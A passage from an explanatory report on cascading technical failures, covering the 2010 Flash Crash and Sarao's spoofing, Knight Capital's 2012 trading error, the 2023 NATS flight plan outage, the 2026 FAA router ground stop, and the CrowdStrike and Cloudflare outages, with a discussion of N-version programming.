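The program's sales rise by more than 80 per cent in three minutes, although no additional investor wants to buy. Each contract it sells adds six to the volume, the sale itself and five resales, which raises the next minute's sales by 0.09 × 6 = 0.54 contracts. Because 0.54 is less than 1, the process settles at about 1,780 contracts a minute. With eleven resales, the figure would be 0.09 × 12 = 1.08, and sales would grow until the order ran out. The same threshold of 1 applies to the generators in the Iberian blackout.

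High-frequency traders had accumulated about 3,300 E-mini contracts by 14:41. Over the next four minutes they sold about 2,000 of these, while trading nearly 140,000 in all. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although longer-term buyers had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders. The E-mini's price fell about 3 per cent in those four minutes.

Standing offers to buy then fell to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price lost another 1.7 per cent. In the 14 seconds from 14:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but increased their combined holding by only about 200, a pattern described in the official account as a "hot-potato" effect.

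### The five-second pause

At 14:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the day's trading records by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains how the safeguard worked. Many traders leave stop orders, instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a chosen level. One such sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. The exchange's software halted trading if a chain of these orders was about to move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, roughly half a per cent. During the halt, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The market then reopened with an auction like the one that starts each trading day.

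Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to rise. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credited the pause with giving traders the chance to supply liquidity. The timing supports that view, but the price had already fallen more than 5 per cent in under five minutes, and bargain hunters might have appeared anyway. The pause also lasted only five seconds, which gave people very little time to reconsider. The auction may have mattered as much as the delay, since it matched the available orders together instead of filling each sale from whichever buy order remained.

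The selling program was still running. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and sold the other 40,000 by about 14:51, while prices were rising quickly. Because the program sold faster during the recovery than during the crash, its speed alone cannot explain the fall, which also required a shortage of buyers.

### From futures to shares

On 6 May, arbitrageurs spread the fall from futures to shares within moments. These traders profit from price differences between closely related assets by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one, which normally keeps the prices in line. As the E-mini fell, they bought it and sold shares in the companies in the index, or units in a fund that tracks the index.

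A second crisis began in individual shares at about 14:45, just before the E-mini began to recover. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop automatically when prices moved beyond certain limits, so that staff could check whether the prices were real and whether the exchanges might later cancel some trades, leaving the firm with unwanted holdings. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew completely. Others traded by hand, but only in a few shares, because they could not keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume.

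Market makers, intermediaries that must quote prices at all times, could meet that duty with stub quotes, which were so far from the market price that nobody was expected to trade at them. Once the genuine quotes had gone, orders to buy or sell at any price were filled at stub quotes, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000. Between 14:40 and 15:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 14:40 values, and the exchanges cancelled them that evening. Even so, more than 98 per cent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10 per cent of their earlier prices.

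The pauses in the two markets had nearly opposite effects. The CME stopped all trading in the E-mini, so nobody could sell while buyers were absent. The firms' own pauses removed their offers to trade but left other people's sell orders active. These pauses protected the firms but removed buyers the market needed, much as the relays in the 2003 blackout protected generators by disconnecting them from a grid that needed their power.

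### What the account records show

Many people blamed high-frequency traders. In a June 2010 survey, over 80 per cent of US retail advisers named heavy reliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the day's volatility, according to a slide presentation of the Kirilenko research, also titled *The Flash Crash*.

Kirilenko and colleagues could test this because they had records identifying the buyer and seller in every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, across more than 15,000 accounts. They classified an account as an intermediary if, over the first three days, it traded regularly but kept its holdings small relative to its trading. They put the 16 most active intermediaries in a high-frequency group and called the rest market makers, although E-mini traders had no formal duty to quote prices.

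Over the four days, the high-frequency traders' combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers' never exceeded 1,500. The two groups were too small to have absorbed an order for 75,000. The study then compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in price. While prices collapsed, the relationship was statistically much the same as on the three earlier days for the high-frequency traders, but it changed for the market makers.

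Even on normal days, high-frequency traders, unlike traditional intermediaries, tended to sell just before the price fell. In the last 100 contracts traded before buyers' best price dropped, they made 55 per cent of the sales that took up a waiting offer to buy, compared with 34 per cent overall and 15 per cent just after the drop. The study links this to "sniping", in which a fast trader accepts an offer before a slower one can withdraw it.

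The presentation concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. Their unchanged behaviour is good evidence that they did not start it, but does not rule out that they made it worse. Selling off holdings quickly matters little when there are many buyers, but can deepen a fall when there are few. The study itself avoids causal claims here because holdings and prices affect each other. Because the official account drew partly on an early version of the study, the study does not independently confirm that account.

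### The dispute over cause

The regulators' staff treated the large automated sale as the trigger, in a market already under stress. Their figures partly support this. Between 14:32 and 14:45, longer-term sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net, while longer-term buyers bought only about 50,000. If the program had not sold its 35,000 and everyone else had behaved the same way, that gap of about 30,000 would have disappeared. But the other longer-term sellers together sold more than the program did. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit".

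CME Group argued in a letter to the SEC that its markets had functioned properly. It reported that traders exchanged 5.7 million June E-mini contracts that day, of which the fund's order made up only 1.3 per cent. The order could still have had a large effect, because much of the volume was resale and few investors were willing to hold the contracts when the fund sold them.

Nanex, a market data company, disputed that the fund's program drove prices down. According to Kirilenko and colleagues' summary, Nanex argued that the program never submitted orders that would trade immediately against existing buy orders, so it would have waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's trading and found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. They suggested that the usual link between futures and the index fund may have broken down, leaving the E-mini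 without some of its usual buyers. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs of trouble hours earlier in a measure of how risky it was for intermediaries to trade. These findings weaken any account that starts at 14:32, but the program may still have made a fragile market worse.

### Navinder Sarao and the line between accident and misuse

When the official account appeared, WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* cited an analyst who said there had been no market manipulation. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London, with fraud and spoofing related to the crash. Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before they trade. Large spoof sell orders make it look as though many people want to sell, which can push the price down and let the spoofer buy at a lower price.

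Sarao fought extradition for a year. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2016). He admitted making at least $12.8 million from the scheme, NDTV reported. In a parallel civil case, the CFTC said he had manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days between April 2010 and March 2014. MLex's *Flash crash trader pleads guilty, agrees to $38 million fine* (2016) reports that the proposed settlement would also ban him permanently from trading.

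The plea established that Sarao spoofed the market, but not how much his orders contributed to the crash. If spoofing on this scale were enough to cause a crash, his spoofing on other days should have caused more of them. His orders could still have discouraged buyers at a bad moment. The account-level study cannot determine their effect, because its data contain only completed trades, not cancelled orders.

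Sarao's spoofing was misuse, since he deliberately deceived other traders for profit, but the crash is best classed as an accident. He had a motive to shift prices briefly, and nothing in the case suggests that he or anyone else intended the market to collapse. The fund was trying to protect its shareholdings, and the arbitrageurs were making the kind of trades that normally keep prices consistent. A crime can therefore contribute to an accident, and investigators may not discover the crime for years.

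### Rules adopted afterwards

In June 2010 the SEC and the exchanges began testing circuit breakers for individual shares. If a share's price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes across all US markets. Sellers had to stop as well, which removed the main weakness of the firms' private pauses. The breakers first covered S&P 500 companies, and in September regulators extended them to about a thousand large companies and some funds. A trial of new procedures for cancelling trades began the same month. CME Group also asked for an end to stub quotes.

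In November 2010 the SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits. The rule is meant to stop a faulty order before it reaches the market, whereas circuit breakers act after prices have moved. It was fully in force by the end of 2011, eight months before Knight Capital's failure.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

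Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how that program lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The program still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg kept sending small orders until a counter showed that it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. This left a latent defect, because Power Peg would no longer stop sending orders if it ran again.

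In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading service at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg. Technicians installed the new code over several days but missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked their work. The staged installation did not reveal the mistake, presumably because orders for the new service would not arrive until it opened on 1 August.

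That morning seven servers handled the orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, averaging nearly 1,500 trades a second. Another part of its system recorded that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the program sending them.

Knight had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 its computers sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After trading opened at 9:30, senior staff saw huge holdings building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Technicians tried to fix the program while it was still trading by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those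 too.

By the end Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Together these positions were larger than the mutual fund's $4.1 billion order in 2010. They distorted the prices of some stocks, including 37 in which the price moved by over 10 per cent while Knight accounted for more than half the trading, but the market as a whole did not collapse. The fund had sold a single contract tied to the whole market, whereas Knight's purchases and sales roughly balanced and were spread across many companies. The SEC's findings also describe no feedback like that of 2010, when other firms' trading sped up the fund's selling. Knight bore most of the cost of its error, although some other traders paid worse prices.

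Any order with the flag set would have activated Power Peg on the old code, so the error was deterministic. A check by a second technician could have found the missed server, and a test of the old code in 2005 could have exposed the missing counter. A control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it could have detected the problem even if no one knew of either mistake. The SEC (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty on Knight in its first case under the market access rule.

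## Air traffic control: one flight plan in 2023, one router in 2026

When a computer failure leaves air traffic controllers without enough reliable information, they can stop more aircraft from taking off. A power grid has no comparable option, because supply must match demand at every moment. Controllers kept aircraft on the ground in this way in the United Kingdom on 28 August 2023 and in the United States on 13 November 2026. Aircraft already in the air stayed safe both times, but each failure disrupted travel for hundreds of thousands of people. The British failure began with a single flight plan, and the American one with the installation of a router, a device that directs data through a network.

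### Two places called DVL

Before a flight, the airline files a plan listing waypoints, which are named positions along the route. Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates air traffic across Europe, converts the plan to a European format, adds more waypoints and sends the result to the countries concerned. In the UK it goes to NATS, the company that controls aircraft flying between airports. A NATS program called FPRSA-R works out which part of the route is in UK airspace and passes the details to the system that supplies the controllers' screens.

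NATS and a panel appointed by the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator, each investigated and reconstructed the 2023 failure. The panel's report is the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

At 08:32 on 28 August, a public holiday, the program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Orly airport in Paris. The plan complied with international rules. The program correctly identified the waypoint APSOV as the aircraft's entry point into UK airspace, then searched for the exit point. It could accept only a waypoint that also appeared in the airline's original plan.

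| Waypoint tested | In the airline's original plan? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SITET | No, Eurocontrol had added it | Rejected |
| ETRAT | No | Rejected |
| DVL (Deauville, France) | The code was there, but it referred to Devil's Lake, North Dakota | Accepted |

Deauville and Devil's Lake share the code DVL. The program matched the French waypoint with the American one, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached Britain, so the resulting route appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it. The program treated this as a critical exception, an error that prevents it from continuing safely, and disconnected itself from the controllers' system.

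A backup took over at once. It was in a separate room with its own power supply and data feed, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware. It received the same plan, made the same match and also disconnected itself. Both systems had stopped within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival. Staff could still enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, but the program typically handled 800 an hour in a busy period.

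This was a common-mode failure caused by a deterministic error. NATS and the program's manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the backup was mainly for hardware failures.

### A defect five years old

According to the CAA panel, over 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another waypoint. The program had still processed more than 15 million plans since September 2018 without this failure, because a duplicate code alone was not enough to cause it.

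NATS identified six conditions that all had to hold. The route had to contain two waypoints with the same code, one on each side of UK airspace, and the second had to be close to the exit point. The airline's plan had to include the first waypoint but omit both the second and the actual exit point. The Los Angeles flight had operated before, but its exact track varied from day to day and had never produced this combination.

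NATS had anticipated duplicates. Its design guide described logic that would have made the program disregard a matching waypoint that came before UK airspace, but Frequentis Comsoft left this logic out of the code. The company told the panel that the coding was more complex than it had expected. NATS had not made every step in the guide a formal requirement, and the tests checked the program's overall output on large numbers of historic and simulated plans.

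The guide already contained the missing rule, so testers could have checked that rule directly with an invented route. NATS and Frequentis Comsoft both argued that testing could not reasonably have caught such a rare combination, but that is true only of a search through every possible flight plan. The panel expected a direct test of the rule and recommended that NATS review how it checks software.

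### Why the software stopped

Controllers rely on flight plan data to know which aircraft are coming, where they will enter and at what height. A wrong route on a controller's screen could contribute to a collision, whereas an outage mostly causes delay. The program therefore stopped rather than pass on a route that made no sense. NATS found no safety incident caused by the failure that day.

It is less clear that one bad plan had to stop all the others. NATS told the panel that the software could not tell whether the problem affected one plan or many. Frequentis Comsoft added that messages must stay in order because a later message may amend an earlier one, and the amendment might make no sense if the program had discarded the original. NATS also said that the program could not hand the plan to staff because the error interrupted the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue.

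The panel still thought that the design should have isolated the offending plan, and it had the better argument. Staff already corrected a small number of rejected plans by hand every day, so they could have handled one more. This plan was hard to remove from the queue because of how the system was designed, and a different design could have avoided the problem. When two separate machines stop on the same message, the likely cause is the message or the shared code, so a simple rule could have set the message aside after the second failure and called an engineer. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the backup should not have received data that had already stopped the main system.

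### Four hours to isolate one message

Restarting the program did not help. A separate messaging system delivered plans from Eurocontrol and removed each one from its queue only after the program acknowledged it. The program had stopped before acknowledging the Los Angeles plan, so that plan stayed at the front of the queue. Each time engineers reconnected the two systems, the messaging system sent the plan again and the program stopped again.

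Engineers had set up a second queue to hold back new messages, but they did not realise that the Los Angeles plan was outside it. Both systems worked as designed, but the connection between them created the loop, the kind of interaction Perrow called complex.

| Time | Engineers | Flights allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both copies of the program stop | No limit yet |
| 08:59 | On-site team tries restarting the software | |
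| 09:06 | Team telephones an on-call specialist | |
| 10:12 | Specialist agrees to come in | |
| 11:00 | | 360 an hour |
| 11:47 | Specialist arrives and tries a full restart | |
| 12:30 | | 60 an hour |
| 12:39 | NATS contacts the manufacturer | |
| 12:58 | Manufacturer shows how to isolate the message | |
| 13:00 | | 30 an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | |
| 18:03 | | All limits lifted |

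NATS had some slack because the controllers' system always held flight data for the next four hours, so it did not need to limit traffic at first. But stored data goes out of date as aircraft change route, height or speed, and NATS estimated that after about two hours staff could no longer keep up with the changes by hand. Storing more hours of data would therefore have helped little.

The slack might have been enough if NATS had called the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, sooner. Automatic processing resumed 1 hour 48 minutes after that call. If NATS had called at 09:06, when it telephoned its own specialist, and the recovery had taken as long, automatic processing would have resumed at 10:54, six minutes before the first limits took effect. This estimate is optimistic, because NATS engineers' earlier work helped the manufacturer rule out several causes quickly. Even so, an earlier call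 would probably have avoided the tightest limits.

The limits applied only to departures from Europe and neighbouring regions, and NATS estimated that about three-quarters of the day's planned flights operated. The CAA estimated that the failure affected over 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 faced delays of more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. Airlines had few spare seats on a holiday weekend, so some passengers did not get home until the end of the week. The panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

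NATS soon added filters to the messaging system to intercept any plan with the same combination, and corrected the program within 21 days. NATS's own engineers could install the filters, which used existing functions, but only once they knew what to look for.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Several organisations asked the panel why the backup did not run different software. NATS used different programs for its most critical systems, such as radar and radio, but said developing, integrating and checking a second flight plan program would cost too much. Neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of any other air traffic service that used a second program for flight plans.

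Such a backup is based on N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and a voter compares the results. With three versions, the voter accepts any answer that two of them share. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. Each version then underwent a million automated tests, as the engineer Jack Ganssle recounts. The individual versions were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than independent errors would explain. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, meaning that so many shared failures would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of occurring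 if the programs had failed independently. They limited this conclusion to the problem they had set.

Shared failures weaken a voter much as they weaken a backup. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 1,000 inputs:

- If the failures are independent, the voter loses its correct majority about 3 times in a million, once for each pair of versions.
- If one input in 10,000 is hard enough to defeat at least two versions, the voter loses its majority about 100 times in a million.
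- A single version with no voter fails 1,000 times in a million.

Together, the three versions are still about ten times as reliable as one, but more than thirty times less reliable than they would be if they failed independently. An engineer who assumed independence could approve a system that was not safe enough.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misrepresented their work and conclusions. They had examined only whether the versions' failures were statistically independent, which is a narrower question than whether several versions are better than one. Separating these questions makes much of the argument easier to understand, since both sides can be right in the example above.

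In a follow-up, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the faults themselves and concluded that minor differences in how the teams worked would do little to reduce the faults behind shared failures. This is evidence that separating the programmers is not enough. If part of a problem is hard, capable people may make mistakes there whatever tools they use.

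Cost was long the main practical objection to *N*-version programming, because *N* versions cost roughly *N* times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply, though versions from similar models may also share errors.

A second program might well have prevented the 2023 NATS failure. The design guide contained the right logic, so another team could have included the rule that Frequentis Comsoft missed. But the rule was in an unexpectedly complex part of the work, where a second team would also have been most likely to make a mistake. Isolating the bad plan would have cost less than a second program and would have worked even if both programs had contained the same mistake.

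### A router in El Dorado, Arkansas

The American failure was in the network that carries radio and radar signals between remote sites and control centres. The contractor L3Harris operates this network for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control. L3Harris was replacing old copper lines with optical fibre and installing new routers to match.

FAA administrator Bryan Bedford described the sequence to a House subcommittee on 1 December 2026. According to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, an L3Harris technician first tried to install a router at El Dorado on 21 October, failed and suspended the work. He returned on 13 November and again had difficulty. He did not know that the main fibre line had a fault, which made the connection unstable and prevented the router from configuring itself.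 Bedford said the technician eventually "forced it through", and that this set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line, which then spread across the network.

The trouble began at about 15:30 Eastern time. The network received around 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to FAA figures in MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. Older equipment became unstable, and radio and radar signals became intermittent at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. The instability also affected several facilities that guide aircraft near airports. Controllers reported problems on both their primary and backup lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground* (2026). As with the two British programs, the backup was not independent of the primary system, because both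 used the same network.

The FAA ordered a ground stop, which kept aircraft across the country from taking off. Nearly 3,500 were already airborne, and controllers guided them down using the remaining signals. L3Harris cut off traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site at Amarillo, Texas, where it had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. That stabilised the network, and departures resumed at 20:15. The FAA also had a broadcasting function disabled on about 60 similar routers.

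Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* refers to "a complete shutdown", but the FAA denies that it lost service completely. Some radar and radio kept working throughout, and critical military, police and medical flights continued. The two published counts of cancellations also differ:

| Source of count | Cancellations on 13 November |
|---|---|
| FAA | About 12,462, including 9,082 by major airlines |
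| FlightAware, a flight-tracking company | 9,132, as well as about 7,030 delays |

Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* gives both totals. They may cover different sets of flights, and neither isolates the effect of the ground stop, because airlines cancel some flights every day for other reasons.

### How one site can overload a network

A thousand connection attempts in four or five seconds is 200 to 250 a second, a small load for modern equipment. But each attempt takes some processing, and a router busy handling them may delay or drop radar data.

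Suppose an old router can answer 150 attempts a second and receives 250. The backlog grows by 100 a second, so after ten seconds 1,000 attempts are waiting and a new one takes nearly seven seconds to get an answer. If the sender tries again after five seconds without a reply, the overload creates more traffic, because new attempts join the backlog while the earlier ones are still waiting.

Broadcasting can multiply the traffic further. A router that broadcasts sends the same message to every device it can reach, and those devices may pass it on. If each sends the message over two more links, one message becomes two, then four, and 1,024 after ten steps. Networks normally prevent this by discarding copies they have already handled. If this safeguard fails and the links form a loop, the same messages can circulate indefinitely. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told a Senate subcommittee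 that the way the router shared data had caused "overloading and looping" in the network, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*.

Rerouting can cause delays because a backup line often has less capacity than the main one. When a fibre line fails, its traffic may move to copper, which carries far less data. A burst that the fibre could have handled can then fill the copper line and delay everything else on it. Similarly, when a power transmission line trips, its power shifts to other lines, as happened in Ohio in 2003.

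### Bad installation or incompatible routers?

Bedford called the preliminary root cause a "bad installation", according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). The evening before, however, L3Harris had blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre, and said it had asked a manufacturer to modify its software.

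These explanations suggest different remedies. If the installation was at fault, technicians should test the line first and stop if a router does not configure itself. A second person could approve any attempt to override the problem, and technicians could do the work at night, when fewer aircraft are flying. If the routers were incompatible, technicians could follow every instruction and still cause the same flood. L3Harris, which has more than 3,600 routers to convert, would then need to correct the software and test the old and new models together, including on faulty lines, before converting the rest of the network.

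Neither explanation is enough alone. L3Harris already had 68 routers of the same model in operation, according to WPXI (2026), so the two types evidently could work together under ordinary conditions. An incompatibility could still have appeared only when a line was unstable. One technician's mistake explains why the flood began that afternoon, but not why work at a remote radio site could disturb 17 control centres. The trouble at Amarillo, where L3Harris had finished its work weeks before, also suggests a weakness beyond El Dorado.

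The newest published findings point to the design of the network. The Wall Street Journal saw a post-mortem by Cisco, which made the older routers, and reported its findings in *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. Cisco found that L3Harris had enabled a broadcasting feature on routers at the edge of the network, although routers with that feature belong at the centre. Cisco also said that the two types of router can work together if the contractor integrates them properly. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose Juniper business made the new routers, said its product had performed as L3Harris configured it.

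Cisco's explanation fits how widely the failure spread better than a single bad installation does, and it is consistent with Bedford's account of how the flood began. But Cisco has an interest in clearing its equipment, just as L3Harris has an interest in blaming the routers. The FAA is also judging a contractor it was responsible for supervising, and Bedford promised the subcommittee closer surveillance of L3Harris.

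Two precautions would contain a flood of connection attempts, whether it came from a careless installation or from incompatible software. One is to limit how many attempts any one site can send. The other is to disable broadcasting wherever it is unnecessary, as the FAA did on about 60 routers after the failure. Better training and a software correction each address one known cause, while these precautions also protect the network from mistakes that nobody has yet identified.

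Faster detection would also have helped. According to The Wall Street Journal, hours passed before an FAA employee helped trace the trouble to El Dorado, and Cisco concluded that the instability lasted longer because L3Harris was slow to notice it. In November 2009, a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor had disrupted the same network and caused hundreds of delays and cancellations. The FAA's report on that failure found that a system for warning engineers about overloaded routers had also failed, much as FirstEnergy's alarms did in 2003.

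In early December 2026 the FAA was still evaluating its preliminary analysis and had found no evidence of a cyberattack. Duffy accused L3Harris of withholding its logs from the day, and L3Harris denied this. He asked his department's inspector general to examine whether the company had breached its contract.

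## Security updates: CrowdStrike in 2024 and Cloudflare in 2025

Engineers can wait for a quiet night to replace a router, but security companies have less choice about timing because attackers keep changing their methods. They send new detection data to the machines they protect as soon as it is ready, in some cases every few minutes, and a fault in the data reaches them just as quickly. In July 2024, one file from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed millions of computers. Cloudflare, whose servers pass traffic between websites and their visitors, disabled large parts of its network twice in late 2025 with changes that spread to all its servers.

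### Why security software runs in the kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, files and devices for every other program. Most programs run outside it, in user mode. If a word processor tries to read memory that does not exist, the kernel closes it and the rest of the computer keeps running, but if code inside the kernel does the same, Windows stops the whole machine.

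Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security companies accept this risk. Code in the kernel can monitor and block program launches and file changes anywhere on the machine. It can load before malicious software that starts ahead of ordinary programs. It may also process heavy network traffic faster, and it is harder for intruders to disable, even with administrator privileges. But it is less resilient, because kernel code cannot fail and restart as an ordinary program can.

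CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, installs a program called a sensor on each protected machine, and part of the sensor is a driver that runs in the kernel. Every new version of the sensor for Windows goes through Microsoft's certification tests. But the sensor also reads content files, which contain patterns of suspicious behaviour, and CrowdStrike can replace these files without changing the sensor's code. The certification tests use the content files current at the time, so they cannot cover files written later.

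### The twenty-first field

Each pattern in a content file follows a template, which lists the fields the pattern may examine. In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor with a new template for detecting attacks through named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how this mismatch went undetected for nearly five months. A pattern can have a wildcard in a field, which matches any value, so the sensor doesn't check the value in that field. All 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field, as did the four patterns it released in March and April. The mismatch was a latent defect, present on every machine with the new sensor but harmless until a pattern required a particular value in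 field 21.

On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more patterns in a file called Channel File 291, and one of them did ask for such a value. The next time a program used a named pipe, the sensor went through these steps:

1. It prepared a list of 20 memory addresses, each showing where it had stored one of the 20 values.
2. It looked up the 21st address. The list had ended, so it read whatever came next in memory.
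3. It checked that this number was not zero, which would have meant that the address was missing.
4. It tried to read from that address. No valid memory existed there, and Windows stopped the machine.

Programmers call this an out-of-bounds read. CrowdStrike and Microsoft published crash records with different leftover numbers, but both numbers were invalid addresses. Checking the requested position against the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added such a check six days later.

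### Why the validator passed the file

Before releasing a content file, CrowdStrike ran it through a program called the Content Validator, which compared each pattern with the template's definition. The new pattern matched this definition, which allowed 21 fields. The fault was in the sensor's code, and the validator did not check how many values that code supplied.

A second validator written from the same definition would have passed the file too. Loading the file into a working sensor on a test machine would have been a better check. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company instead relied on a March stress test, the validator and the success of its earlier patterns. The stress test and the earlier patterns had never made the sensor read field 21, so neither was evidence that it could.

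### Seventy-eight minutes

CrowdStrike used a staged rollout for new versions of the sensor, in which a change goes to a few machines first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Each new version went to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to customers who had volunteered to get it early, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

CrowdStrike applied none of this to content files, which it regarded as configuration data rather than code and designed for responding quickly to new threats. But the data determined what the code did, including which position in the list it read. A customer who had deliberately stayed a version behind was not protected if that version contained the new template.

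CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. The disruption was out of proportion to that share because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, puts the damage in the billions of dollars.

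### Why withdrawal did not repair the machines

Withdrawing the file protected machines that connected after 05:27, but the sensor had already saved it to disk on the machines that crashed. When one of them restarted, the driver loaded early, read the same file and crashed again. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that the machines entered reboot loops. A machine had to stay running long enough to download a replacement file, and the driver could crash it first. NATS engineers had faced a similar loop in 2023, when each restart of their program brought back the flight plan that had stopped it.

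Repairing one machine was simple. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes the fix as starting Windows in safe mode, which leaves out most added software, and deleting the file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports that somebody had to do this on each computer unless the organisation's administrators could automate it. At 15 minutes a machine, 8.5 million repairs by hand would take more than two million hours.

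CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows sensors online had returned to more than 97 per cent of its level before the update by 24 July, and to about 99 per cent by 29 July. These figures include sensors that never crashed, so they overstate the share of crashed machines that staff had repaired by each date. Staff could have avoided much of this work if the sensors had returned to their previous content file after a crash.

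### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Every request to a website that uses Cloudflare passes through a proxy, a program that applies security checks before sending the request on. One check uses a machine-learning model to score how likely the request is to have come from a bot, an automated program. Website owners can block requests based on that score. A file lists the traits of the request, called features, that the model uses as inputs. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to all its servers, because the operators of malicious bots change tactics quickly.

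Cloudflare (2025) published an account of the failure the same day. At 11:05 UTC its engineers began changing the permissions on the database that produces the feature file. The database held one set of tables and a second set underlying it. Users had previously seen only the first set when they listed columns, but the change let them see both. The query that built the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name without specifying the set, so it now returned duplicates.

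The proxy reserved memory for up to 200 features, and the model normally used about 60. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but the number of entries must have more than tripled to exceed 200. The proxy detected that the file was over the limit, but its programmers had used a command that assumes success and halts the program otherwise. Visitors to many websites saw an error page.

CrowdStrike's sensor lacked a length check, whereas Cloudflare's proxy had one but no sensible way to continue when the file failed the check. Stopping was defensible for the NATS flight plan program because a wrong route could endanger aircraft. A missing bot score is much less dangerous. If the proxy had passed requests through unscored, some unwanted bots would have reached websites for a few hours.

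The failure was in ordinary code that read a list and enforced a limit, not in the model's predictions. The code would have failed in the same way if the list had contained rules written by hand. An older version of the proxy, which still served some customers, kept passing traffic but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also blocked many human visitors. Cloudflare attributes these incorrect scores to the bad file as well. More training data or a more accurate model would not have prevented either failure.

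### Why staff suspected an attack

Cloudflare was changing the permissions on one part of the database cluster at a time. Every five minutes the query ran on some part of the cluster, and it produced a bad file only if that part had already changed. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again until every part of the cluster was producing bad files.

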